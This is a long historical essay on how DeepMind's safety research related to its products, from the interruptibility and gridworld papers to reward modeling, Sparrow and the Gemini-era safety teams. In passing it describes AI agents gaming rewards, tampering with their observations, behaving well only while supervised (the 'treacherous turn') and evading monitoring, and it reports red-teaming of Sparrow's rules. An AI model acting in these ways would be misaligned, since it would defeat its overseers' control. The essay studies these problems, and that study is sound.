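At least one agent failed on each of the specification problems. Neither agent had any way to find out about a score it couldn't see, and Leike and colleagues said they expected these failures. The experiments show that the problems can arise in very simple conditions, but they can't show how often such failures would occur in a working product. They also gave other researchers something to test solutions on.

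The team thought that specification should probably have priority over robustness. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so ordinary training already pushes it to become more robust. But an agent has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward, since its points may come from the fault. A company that wanted help with its existing services might well have put robustness first, because engineers in a cooling plant worry about disturbances and broken limits every day.

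Leike and colleagues wrote that they chose their problems with the safety of AGI and other "very powerful artificial agents" in mind, and that this research complements work on the short-term problems of deploying current systems. This is the most direct evidence in the four papers against the idea that applied work set the agenda.

The sources of the individual problems are mostly consistent with this. Armstrong had described a version of the absent supervisor, and the team built its own version with Max Harms and others at MIRI. Bostrom had written about a similar danger he called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it no longer has to. The tomato world came from a suggestion by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, but the underlying problem is older. Orseau and Mark Ring had argued in 2011 that a reinforcement learning agent would be vulnerable to any device that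 let it alter its own observations. The boat race simplifies a video game in which researchers at OpenAI had seen an agent collect points without finishing the course.

Three of the robustness problems came from mainstream machine learning, where researchers had studied changing data, hostile inputs and safe exploration for years. These problems are closer to what applied engineers deal with, but none of the paper's examples comes from a Google service. The examples include a robot arm that must not strain its joints and a real case of a system that behaves differently under supervision, the diesel cars that manufacturers designed to detect emissions tests.

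### Reward modeling and the prospect of products

In 2018 the team set out a longer plan for the problem of unwritten goals. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". They proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. This approach generalizes the 2017 method.

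The plan assumes that software can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption is plausible for a backflip but less so for a scientific paper or a large computer program, which a person might need weeks to check. For such cases Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. A user first trains a simple agent, *A*₁, by judging its work directly. *A*₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, *A*₂, which in turn helps the user judge the work of *A*₃.

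One example from Leike and colleagues is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train agents to do it in the same way. But if the summarizing agent misses a hole in the plot, the user will reward a worse novel, and the error may grow at the next stage. The researchers treated this accumulation of errors as an open question.

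Leike and colleagues proposed a research direction without presenting new experiments, and they stressed that success was not guaranteed. Their most worrying evidence came from an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed, because the agent had found the model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues thought such exploitation might be the greatest weakness of their approach.

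Of the four papers, this one has the most to do with products. Its aim was for machine learning to order food, answer emails, write software and run businesses. It gave the example of a personal assistant that must never write certain emails, and argued that alignment research could get ahead of "future bottlenecks to the deployment of ML systems". A company that hoped to sell such an assistant would have wanted this research.

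But DeepMind's systems could not yet do any of these tasks, and the paper names no Google service as their source. Low cost also mattered for safety, because developers would be tempted to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or performed worse. The paper is therefore fair evidence that the team was thinking about future products by late 2018. It gives some support to the idea that expected products helped motivate safety work, but almost none to the claim that the problem came from cooling, WaveNet or the Play recommender.

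### Specification, robustness and assurance

The team started a public blog in September 2018. Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2018), announced its first article in the post *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. "Building safe artificial intelligence", by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification (stating the right goal), robustness (withstanding disturbances), and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation).

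Two of these categories had already appeared in the gridworlds paper, which Ortega helped to write. Assurance was new, and it sounds the most like applied engineering. DeepMind had announced its autonomous cooling system a month earlier, with continuous monitoring and a human override. The timing makes an influence possible, but the safety researchers had been studying control since Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, so the idea need not have come from the cooling system.

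The three categories are also so broad that almost any safety problem fits one of them. In a server hall, the temperature limit belongs under specification, a faulty sensor under robustness and an off switch under assurance, and they would fit even if Ortega and Maini had never thought about server halls. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later used the same categories for machine learning in general.

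Analytics India Magazine described the team's work as mostly theoretical, with technical ideas that designers of practical systems could use. If that is right, the safety team's work was expected to influence applications, not the other way around. But this is only a journalist's summary, so it is weak evidence.

### The people behind the problems

Most of the team's founding members had formed their interests before they worked at DeepMind. Leike wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, then moved to the Future of Humanity Institute and, by November 2016, to DeepMind. Tom Everitt, who worked on the gridworlds, was at both DeepMind and the Australian National University, and he and Hutter surveyed the field in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). Orseau had also published with Hutter, as had Legg by 2007. At least four of the gridworlds paper's eight authors had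 therefore written papers with Hutter.

Hutter's theory gave these researchers a way to study agents more capable than any that existed. It describes an agent only by what it observes, what it does and what reward it seeks, so they could ask, without building an ideal agent, whether it would tamper with its reward or avoid an off switch. Such questions arise as soon as someone takes the idea of a very capable agent seriously, as Legg and his colleagues had for years.

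The institutes in Oxford and Berkeley gave the safety team problems to study, and their researchers also met with it regularly. At one of the seminars DeepMind held jointly with the Future of Humanity Institute, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of the institute led a discussion of a method from Stuart Russell's group in which a machine learns a person's goals by cooperating with them. In May 2016, ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop called "The Control Problem in AI".

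DeepMind influenced the safety team's agenda mostly through its research on games. Rainbow descended from the 2013 Atari program, A2C came from the same line of work, and the experiments on human preferences also used Atari games. By 2018 the team had also moved somewhat away from MIRI's approach, which concentrated on the mathematical foundations of ideal agents. Leike and colleagues wrote that solving those problems would still leave a gap before anyone could align an agent in practice, while reward modeling could benefit directly from progress in deep learning, a natural conclusion to reach in a laboratory full of deep learning experts.

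The names in the four papers give no sign of a similar exchange with the applied group. No one who signed DeepMind's announcements about cooling or WaveNet is an author of the papers or is thanked by name in them. The people thanked in the gridworlds paper include Bostrom, Ord and Christiano.

Leike described his research problems as "orthogonal to capability", which is consistent with this. Business Insider found the description on his website in November 2016, alongside his aim of making machine learning "robust and beneficial". He had only recently joined DeepMind, so he was probably describing interests he brought with him rather than work he had been assigned.

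The phrase is weaker evidence about commerce than it seems, since a company that sells cleaning robots needs them to have the right goal as well as the skill to pursue it. Goals and skill were also not fully separate. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a more capable agent is more likely to surprise its designers, but may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. Pushmeet Kohli, who led other research at DeepMind on robustness, rejected any sharp division. 80,000 Hours reported his view that making AI reliable is part of designing it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing a bridge.

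### What silence about applied work can prove

None of the four papers names cooling, WaveNet or any other Google deployment as the source of its problem. The omission means little for the first, which Orseau and Armstrong published before Google announced the cooling results. Secrecy did not keep the cooling work out of the other three, since other DeepMind researchers used data-center cooling as an example in a paper on safe exploration. There was also some reason to include it, because a real example makes a paper more persuasive and this one reflected well on DeepMind.

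As a rough calculation, suppose that authors who had drawn on the cooling work would mention it half the time, and that others would still mention it one time in ten as a handy example. The probability of an omission is then 0.5 if the work influenced them and 0.9 if it didn't, so each omission multiplies the odds of an influence by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Omissions in three independent papers would cut the odds to about a sixth. But Leike, Martic and Legg wrote all three papers with various colleagues, and if they preferred imaginary examples, the second and third omissions add little evidence to the first.

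The absence of a record is even weaker evidence about work that Google kept private. An engineer could have described a problem to Leike over lunch, and Leike might not have been allowed to repeat it. The dated sources therefore count for more than the missing ones. Armstrong's 2015 proposal and Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument show where two of the problems came from, which leaves less for an unrecorded conversation to explain.

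Nor can the papers reveal whether DeepMind's managers paid for the research because they expected Google to sell a capable assistant one day.

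## Where applied engineering and safety research met

The clearest link between DeepMind's cooling work and its safety research is a January 2018 paper on safe exploration, or learning without breaking limits. None of its six authors worked on the papers on interruption, human preferences, gridworlds or reward modeling. Other DeepMind researchers who also had no part in those papers wrote about the difficulty of deploying learned software, about recommendations, and about proving that a neural network behaves as intended. Whether applied work shaped DeepMind's safety research therefore depends partly on which researchers' work is counted as safety research.

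### A safety layer for cooling plants and robots

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gave a data-center cooling unit as its first example of a physical system "where critical constraints must never be violated". It cited Evans and Gao's 2016 announcement as a sign that reinforcement learning was reaching industry. Cooling also fits the paper's setup, which assumed that engineers have sensors with fixed limits, records from human operators or older software, and a cautious backup controller that takes over when a reading gets too close to its limit.

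Reinforcement learning is hard to use on equipment that must stay within limits, because an agent that starts by acting at random has to break a limit many times before a penalty teaches it not to. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, engineers can train software to rule out the unsafe ones. But a pump can run at any speed within its range, so no list covers every option. Dalal and colleagues let the agent propose any action, then corrected the action before it reached the machine.

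For each limit, they trained a small neural network to predict the next reading as

*c*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a*,

where *s* is the current situation, *c*(*s*) is the present reading, *a* is the action, and *g*(*s*) measures how strongly the action moves the reading. The network can make *g* depend on the situation in a complicated way, but within any one situation the effect of the action is a straight line. If the prediction is within the limit *C*, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the safety layer, as they called it, replaces the proposed action *a*₀ with the nearest one that satisfies the limit:

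*a*\* = *a*₀ − λ*g*, where λ = (*c* + *g*·*a*₀ − *C*) / (*g*·*g*).

Suppose the present reading is 0.5, *g* is 2, the limit is 1.5 and the agent proposes an action of 0.8. The predicted reading is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1, which is 0.6 too high. λ is therefore 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the corrected action is 0.8 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.5, which gives a predicted reading of 1.5. An action of 0.4 would have needed no correction, because its predicted reading is 1.3.

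With two controls, the layer makes the larger change to the one with more effect. If *g* is (2, 1) and the agent proposes (0.8, 0.4) in the same situation, the prediction is 2.5. The layer reduces the first control by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, which again brings the prediction to 1.5.

The formula takes little compute, but it assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. This is reasonable for a robot near the closest of several obstacles, but less convincing for a building. The BCOOLER trials in commercial buildings had 24 limits on measurements such as temperature and flow, and a hot afternoon could plausibly bring a building near several of them at once. Dalal and colleagues suggested merging two limits into one, and left the harder case of many limits for later work.

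The experiments used four tasks in a physics simulator, with no real cooling plant or records from one. In two tasks, the agent steered a ball toward a moving target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it flew a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. The ball represented heat, which follows the same type of equation, and the spaceship represented heavier things, such as water moving through pumps.

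The researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in three ways, with ten runs of each. Without protection, the agent often hit the boundaries. With a penalty for going near a boundary, a significant share of attempts still ended in a violation at all six penalty-zone widths they tried. With the safety layer, the agent never broke a limit in any run of any task. It also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned to reach the target reliably.

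The count of zero violations covers only the reinforcement learning phase. Before that, the researchers trained the predictor on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and an episode ended when time ran out or the agent broke a limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but no operator would let software try random settings in a data center until something went wrong. A real plant would have to use its old records instead, and the paper does not specify which records would be good enough.

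When the agent held a single random action throughout each episode, the predictor became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem in real buildings with networks trained on an old controller's steady settings.

This is good evidence that applied work gave DeepMind researchers a motive and some of their assumptions, but the problem itself came from earlier research. Dalal and colleagues built on a 1999 book about decisions under constraints and on several earlier attempts at safe learning. They did not cite the gridworlds paper, which had included a test of safe exploration the year before. Two groups of DeepMind researchers seem to have worked on the same problem at about the same time without much reference to each other.

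Gal Dalal was at the Technion, an Israeli university, as well as at DeepMind. Cosmin Paduraru later helped write the account of the BCOOLER trials, so at least one of the paper's authors worked on both safe exploration research and actual cooling.

### Nine obstacles to putting learning into service

Todd Hester, another of the six, also co-wrote a broader paper about deployment. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) asked why a method that did so well in games had made slow progress elsewhere. They listed nine obstacles and illustrated many of them with working systems. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold worked at Google Brain, and his co-authors worked at DeepMind.

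| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records | New software has only the logs of the controller it replaces |
| Few chances to learn | There is often just one plant, and experiments on it are expensive |
| Many measurements and controls | The sensors and equipment that cool a Google data center |
| Safety limits | A maximum temperature, which applies even while the software is learning |
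| Hidden or changing conditions | A pump loses efficiency, or a user's state of mind changes |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Owners find that other measures matter once the software improves one |
| Explanations | Operators want to know why the software did something unexpected |
| Decisions in real time | Milliseconds for a recommendation, minutes for a building |
| Delays | A recommender may wait weeks to learn whether its choice was good |

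Most of these are problems of reliability or efficiency, but one row concerns unclear goals. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that the owners of a system often "do not have a clear picture of what they want to optimize", and that much of the work of deployment goes into writing the reward. They also noted that operators may take a safety limit for granted and never specify it. The BCOOLER team had run into the same difficulty with facility managers.

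Applied engineers also had to state the right goal, a problem at the center of the technical safety team's work. They could use different solutions because they could ask a plant manager questions, and the goal was usually a few measurable quantities. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore recommended working closely with the product's owner and reporting each part of the reward separately, so that the owner could see the tradeoffs the software made. For cases where nobody can write the reward, they pointed to research on inferring it from demonstrations, but in that discussion they did not mention the reward modeling plan that Leike and colleagues had published in 2018.

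"Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning" proposed a simulated humanoid as a test for new algorithms. Researchers would train it on data recorded from another controller, add delays to its motors, and count how often it exceeded limits on its joints or on the force of its steps. As with the safety layer, practical work influenced the choice of problems, but the proposed experiments stayed in a simulator.

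The evidence of influence is strong here because the paper is explicitly about deployment. But it dates from 2019, after the technical safety team had published its main papers on interruption, preferences and reward modeling, so it can't have set the agenda for them. Some of the experience behind it may be older.

### Recommenders that change their users

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), five DeepMind researchers described how a recommender can alter the tastes it is meant to predict. In their terms, an echo chamber forms when seeing an item repeatedly strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it, and a filter bubble is the narrow selection that the recommender shows.

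They represented a user's interest in an item by a number, *μ*, and in their simulation the user clicks on the item with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*μ*)).

A click raises the user's interest by a small amount, say 0.01, and a display without a click lowers it by the same amount. At an interest of 2, the user clicks 88 percent of the time, so the interest rises by about 0.0076 per display on average. At −2, it falls by as much. At zero, the average change is zero, but a few chance clicks will push the interest to one side, and it then tends to keep moving in that direction. Jiang and colleagues called a system degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from its starting point, and proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the recommender keeps showing the item forever.

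In the simulation, a user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 rounds. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to about five items. The fifth chose at random and distorted the user's interests much more slowly. An ideal recommender, given advance knowledge of how strongly each item would reinforce itself, distorted them fastest. The best remedies were to keep some randomness in the recommendations and to add new items steadily.

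That ideal recommender also collected the most clicks in the long run, so on this model a company that earns money from clicks has a commercial reason to make the problem worse. This is a specification problem in a realistic product, because the software maximizes clicks rather than what a thoughtful designer would want for the user. It also fits poorly with the commercial-demand explanation, at least until users notice and leave, because research on the problem would protect users but lose the company some of the clicks it earns money from.

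The work by Jiang and colleagues has only a weak link to Google's own recommenders. They tested no Google service, used synthetic data alone, and cited a paper on YouTube's recommendations just as background. They did thank Timothy Mann, who had studied delayed feedback in recommender systems. DeepMind's engineers had corrected the Google Play recommender for how often the store displayed each app, but that correction does not address the possibility that exposure changes the person.

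The authors had varied backgrounds. Tor Lattimore had worked with Marcus Hutter on the ideal agent that Orseau and Armstrong adapted in their paper on interruption. Silvia Chiappa appeared with a leader of DeepMind's ethics unit in *AI for everyone*, an episode of DeepMind's podcast about the ethics of AI. Pushmeet Kohli, the last author, led a team that worked to make machine learning dependable.

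### Kohli's team and the case for deployment

Kohli joined DeepMind from Microsoft Research in about 2017. He explained his reasons for the work in Wiblin and Harris's June 2019 interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. He said he had quickly realized that it was extremely important to make sure DeepMind's techniques "can be safely deployed in the real world", and that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all supported this view.

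Kohli's stated motive was deployment in general, and his examples were airplane software, the electricity grid and the crashes of old versions of Windows. When Robert Wiblin asked which DeepMind product might improve listeners' lives within ten years, and suggested maps, Kohli replied that DeepMind judged itself more by the technologies it developed and what they enabled than by any one task. This suggests that product teams were not bringing him their faults to fix, though he may not have been free to discuss Google's internal requests.

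Kohli also denied that safety work holds back progress. He said that a driver without a seat belt will probably complete a one-kilometer trip, but that on a journey around the world, drivers who wear one are more likely to finish. Like the commercial-demand explanation, this argument gives an ambitious company a selfish reason to pay for safety, but a laboratory with nothing to sell could accept it too.

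His team set out its methods in a March 2019 post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, originally titled "Towards Robust and Verified AI" and now called *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. The post began with a weakness of ordinary testing. Engineers usually train a network on one set of examples and test it on another, which measures average performance and can miss rare but disastrous failures. In the post's example, an image classifier was more than 99 percent confident that a picture showed a sloth. After changes of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, too small for a person to notice, it was equally confident that the picture showed a race car.

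The team built programs that search for the situations most likely to make an agent fail, and found in minutes some faults that random testing would have taken days to find. Agents that matched people on average at navigating simulated mazes failed completely in some very simple ones.

Searching can reveal a fault but can't prove that none remains, so Kohli's team used bounds for that. A room contains infinitely many points, he told Wiblin, but six flat surfaces are enough to enclose them all. Similarly, software can calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is between 0 and 0.2. An engineer who needs the output to stay below 0.3 then has a proof for every input in the range, without testing any of them.

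The bounds can be too loose, so a failed proof does not show that the network is faulty. For example, if a later unit subtracts this output from a copy of itself, the answer is always zero, but a method that tracks the two copies separately will allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Kohli and colleagues were also working on tighter bounds and on training networks so that proofs would be easier to find. They reported results on two standard collections of small images, and did not name any Google service as the source of the problem or as somewhere they had applied the methods.

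The post's list of future directions comes close to the technical safety team's concerns. Kohli and colleagues wrote that the correct behavior is often hard to state precisely, so systems would have to start from partial instructions and learn the rest from people's feedback. They thanked Leike for his contribution to the post. Kohli described his own group and the technical AGI safety team as "two sister teams" that worked very closely and shared techniques. His team dealt with existing problems, while the other dealt with very hard ones he expected in a few years. He thought the basic issues were similar, but that an AGI raised one unusual difficulty. Engineers can use a narrow language to describe what they want from a system with a narrow job, but nobody knows what language would be adequate for a system that can attempt anything.

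If concerns from working services reached the technical safety team, they most likely came through this close relationship. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who was particularly close to both kinds of work, co-wrote the safety-layer paper, belonged to Kohli's group by March 2019, and was among the people Jiang and colleagues thanked. But shared techniques and colleagues show only that ideas could have passed between the two groups. None of these sources describes Leike or Legg taking up a problem from the cooling or Google Play work.

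### The ethics unit and the health reviewers

DeepMind also set up two bodies that were closer to its applied work and further from technical research. The first was a panel of independent reviewers for its health projects. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the panel had existed since DeepMind Health launched in February 2016. The Royal Free had begun transferring patient data a few months earlier, in November 2015.

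DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel had nine members. Suleyman and King (2017) said the members had full access to the company's work (*Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*). Julian Huppert, the chair, called the panel a "very unusual and brave arrangement for a commercial company" (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). The panel's first report covered data law, security, clinical usefulness and patient involvement (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). In 2018 the panel added DeepMind's business model and the company's relationship with Alphabet to these topics, according to the Science Media Centre.

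None of these topics has much to do with how a learning system acquires its goals.

The other body was DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit that Sean Legassick and Verity Harding announced on 3 October 2017 in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. Its aims were to help technologists "put ethics into practice" and to help society anticipate the effects of AI. It had eight staff, and DeepMind planned to triple that number within a year.

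SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) tied the unit's launch to the Royal Free affair in its headline. The Information Commissioner had ruled against the hospital trust three months earlier. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, which would put its start in about spring 2016. The ruling came more than a year later and can't have prompted the plan, though it may have affected when and how DeepMind announced it.

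The ethics unit shared some vocabulary with the technical safety team. Harding and Legassick started from the premise, quoted in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that all AI applications "should remain under meaningful human control". Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, published the year before, dealt with one technical part of human control. DeepMind could have staffed either project without the other, since the premise is a rule about what people should build and Orseau and Armstrong's results concerned how particular algorithms learn.

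### Where to draw the line around the safety team

The answer to whether applied work influenced safety research at DeepMind changes as the boundary of the safety team widens.

| Who counts | What applied work is known to have contributed |
|---|---|
| The technical AGI safety team around Legg | No documented problem or test |
| Also Kohli's team | A general concern with safe deployment |
| Also the authors on safe exploration, deployment and recommenders | Cooling as a motive, and practical obstacles as research problems |
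| Also the ethics unit and the health reviewers | A hospital service that led DeepMind to create the review panel |

The narrow definition of the safety team follows DeepMind's own organization, even though the team's topics overlap with those of applied research. Kohli spoke of the technical AGI safety team as a separate group, and its papers share hardly any authors with the applied papers. The definition would be circular if it instead excluded researchers for working on cooling, because then the safety team could not work on cooling by definition.

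There are also reasons to define the safety team broadly. Kohli's team called its work safety, and one of its members, Chongli Qin, presented her research on reliable networks in a talk called *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, which the Effective Altruism Forum published. Many of that forum's readers care about the long-term risks that occupied Legg's group. But Kohli also thought that every practitioner should worry about whether a system will behave as intended. If that concern were enough to make someone part of the safety team, most of DeepMind's engineers would be part of it, and it would be unsurprising that their work influenced the team.

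A writer has to use the same definition of the safety team when dating its start as when listing its work. Kohli joined DeepMind after Google had announced the cooling results, so his team can't support the claim that safety work came before applied work. That claim can only be about the narrower team, and anyone who makes it can't also credit that team with the research on verification or safe exploration. Critics of the claim have to be equally consistent. The safety-layer paper shows that cooling influenced some safety research, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind hired a safety researcher in about 2013.

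### From safety research to the cooling controls

The safety researchers could also have influenced the applied work, if they helped to design the eight safeguards on the autonomous cooling system. The dates make this unlikely for the safety layer. DeepMind's patent application of January 2017 already described software that discards actions likely to break a limit and penalizes uncertain ones. Gamble and Gao's graph of the autonomous system's performance begins in September 2017, four months before Dalal and colleagues' paper. Dalal and colleagues also described backup controllers as something that critical systems already had, so for that safeguard the paper seems to have followed engineering practice.

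BCOOLER did not use the safety layer, although it was the later version of the software most likely to do so, because Paduraru had helped to invent the layer and worked on both projects. BCOOLER discarded forbidden actions, whereas the safety layer moved them to the nearest permitted one.

The human override is harder to judge by date, because Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption appeared in June 2016, before the autonomous system was running. But industrial plants had manual overrides long before either, and the cooling engineers needed no theory to include one. BCOOLER also had no obvious way to learn to resist the override, because it predicted energy use, temperatures and similar readings, not whether an operator was about to step in.

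BCOOLER's networks learned only from periods when BCOOLER itself was in control, so nothing that happened after a person handed the plant back to the old controller affected their training. Orseau and Armstrong might have recommended this feature, but Luo and colleagues chose it because they had had trouble with the old controller's records.

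## How DeepMind's safety work changed once it built chatbots for release

Chatbots are the clearest example of a product whose value depends on alignment methods. If products shape a safety team's agenda, DeepMind's work on chatbots should have left evidence of this in its researchers' papers, acknowledgments and accounts of their work. That evidence also makes it clearer what is missing from the papers of 2016 to 2018.

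### Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind did not release

In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* described Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can look things up with Google Search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's language models, and trained it on human judgments, as Christiano and Leike had trained agents to play Atari games in 2017.

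Paid raters chose the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to make Sparrow break it. The researchers used the raters' answers to train one model that predicts which reply people will prefer and another that predicts whether a reply breaks a given rule.

Sparrow could then draft eight replies, four of them using search results, and show the user the one with the highest score:

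*S* = exp(*R*) / (exp(*R*) + exp(*M*)) × (*q*₁ × … × *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *R* is the reply's predicted preference score, *M* is the average score, and each *q* is the predicted probability that the reply follows one of the *n* rules. A reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow all 23 rules scores 0.5. Another reply scores one point above average on preference and is certain to follow 22 of the rules, but has only a 10 percent chance of following the other. Its score is 0.73 × 0.905, or about 0.66, so Sparrow would show the reply that probably breaks a rule. A high preference score can outweigh a likely violation, and the more rules there are, the less a single violation lowers the score.

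Raters judged 78 percent of Sparrow's factual answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61 percent for a version of Chinchilla that was given only written instructions and always searched the web. A supported answer could still be false, because a web page can be wrong. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. But the training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that Sparrow too easily found convincing web pages to support bad answers. They had also collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being.

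DeepMind did not release Sparrow as a product, and the researchers wrote that the rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". But they had asked an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice, as a company does when it has real users in mind. They also hoped that dialogue would help people supervise more capable AI, for example by having agents argue for and against their own earlier answers. The paper therefore supports both a commercial motive and a longer-term one. DeepMind's researchers were working on the faults of chatbots before the company had one to sell, so the arrival of capable language models may have been enough to change their work.

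At least one of Sparrow's rules, that it must not pretend to be human, has a counterpart in Google's products. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly thanks to the work of Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who co-wrote the Sparrow paper. In this case the research seems to have influenced the product.

### The merger and the new safety organization

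Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain on 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that the combined unit would deliver "AI research and products" and needed to work "with greater speed". Alba and Love described the merger as an effort to keep up with rivals. They also reported that, according to Google workers, the company was already compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

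Google then quickly brought DeepMind's research and its own products closer together. In April 2024 it moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). Later that year it also put the team behind the Gemini app, its public chatbot, under Hassabis. Neowin's *Google moves Gemini app team under DeepMind to better compete with OpenAI* reported that Google wanted better feedback between the app team and DeepMind, and faster releases.

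DeepMind announced a new organization, AI Safety and Alignment, in February 2024. It combined existing teams and was hiring more people, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). Its head was Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The organization's stated aims would suit either a chatbot or an AGI. Dragan told TechCrunch, in remarks that cur.at reproduced, that the work aimed to help models understand human preferences and values and "to know what they don't know".

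The organization's near-term tasks suited a chatbot much better. Best of AI's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024), a summary of the TechCrunch report, listed them as preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and not amplifying bias. Such a summary is a weak source, but the commercial-demand explanation predicts these tasks.

### How Gemini work and longer-term research are divided

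The researchers who lead the longer-term work have given the best accounts of who does what. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described three groups in Dragan's organization. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on methods that allow for people's different values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It is the closest successor to the group that the press discovered in 2016. Legg was its executive sponsor, and Krakovna was still a member.

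The AGI team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, for a total of about 90 percent. This growth came as DeepMind acquired a major product, which is consistent with the commercial-demand explanation. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that ChatGPT convinced many people, including Google's managers, that AGI might be near.

The AGI team did not immediately turn to Gemini as it grew. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had historically "avoided working on things that were current-day priorities for Gemini", because such work took a lot of effort and its problems seemed poor analogies for future risks. A separate group looked after the product, so the AGI team did not have to.

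DeepMind has since changed its approach to safety. In a new area called Deep Alignment, researchers take on projects that seem likely to carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to build the results into the product. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons. Today's models may closely resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress in aligning them may transfer. Choices made now may also affect how later models turn out. And if AI advances very quickly, the next few Gemini models could be doing AI research.

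None of these reasons is that a customer or product manager asked for help. But the researchers gave these reasons themselves, and a team that recruits people worried about existential risk would naturally emphasize them. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, are more convincing when they admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to useful work on present ones. A team that took its problems from Gemini's developers would be unlikely to have that fault.

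### Which tasks depend on a model about to ship

The team's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, came closest to the product. In 2024 it focused on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. The technique did poorly on practical tasks, so the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere, including to probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag signs of a particular problem, such as misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks fifteen people by name for their work on adding probes to Gemini services already in use.

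| Work | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Safety training for Gemini | The model about to ship |
| Probes that detect misuse | Gemini in public use |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | New models, but for risks the researchers chose in advance |
| Monitors for AI agents inside Google | Systems that Google itself uses |
| Deep Alignment | Future AI, with the results going into current models |
| Debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge | Future AI |

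Tests for dangerous abilities are the hardest to classify. They fall under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for deciding which abilities in its most advanced models would be dangerous and what to do about them. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the first version contained no commitments, but said the team had in practice run its tests on Gemini 1.5. According to Shah and Farquhar, version 2 explained more clearly which precautions each level of danger calls for and added a section on misalignment. Version 3 added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, and version 3.1 added levels for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

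The framework report on Gemini 3 Pro describes an assessment of the model's ability to act without being noticed, its awareness of its own situation and whether people could follow its written reasoning. The assessment also drew on partner teams' research into manipulation and cyberattacks. A release determines which model the staff have to assess and by when. But customer demand is a poor explanation for testing whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

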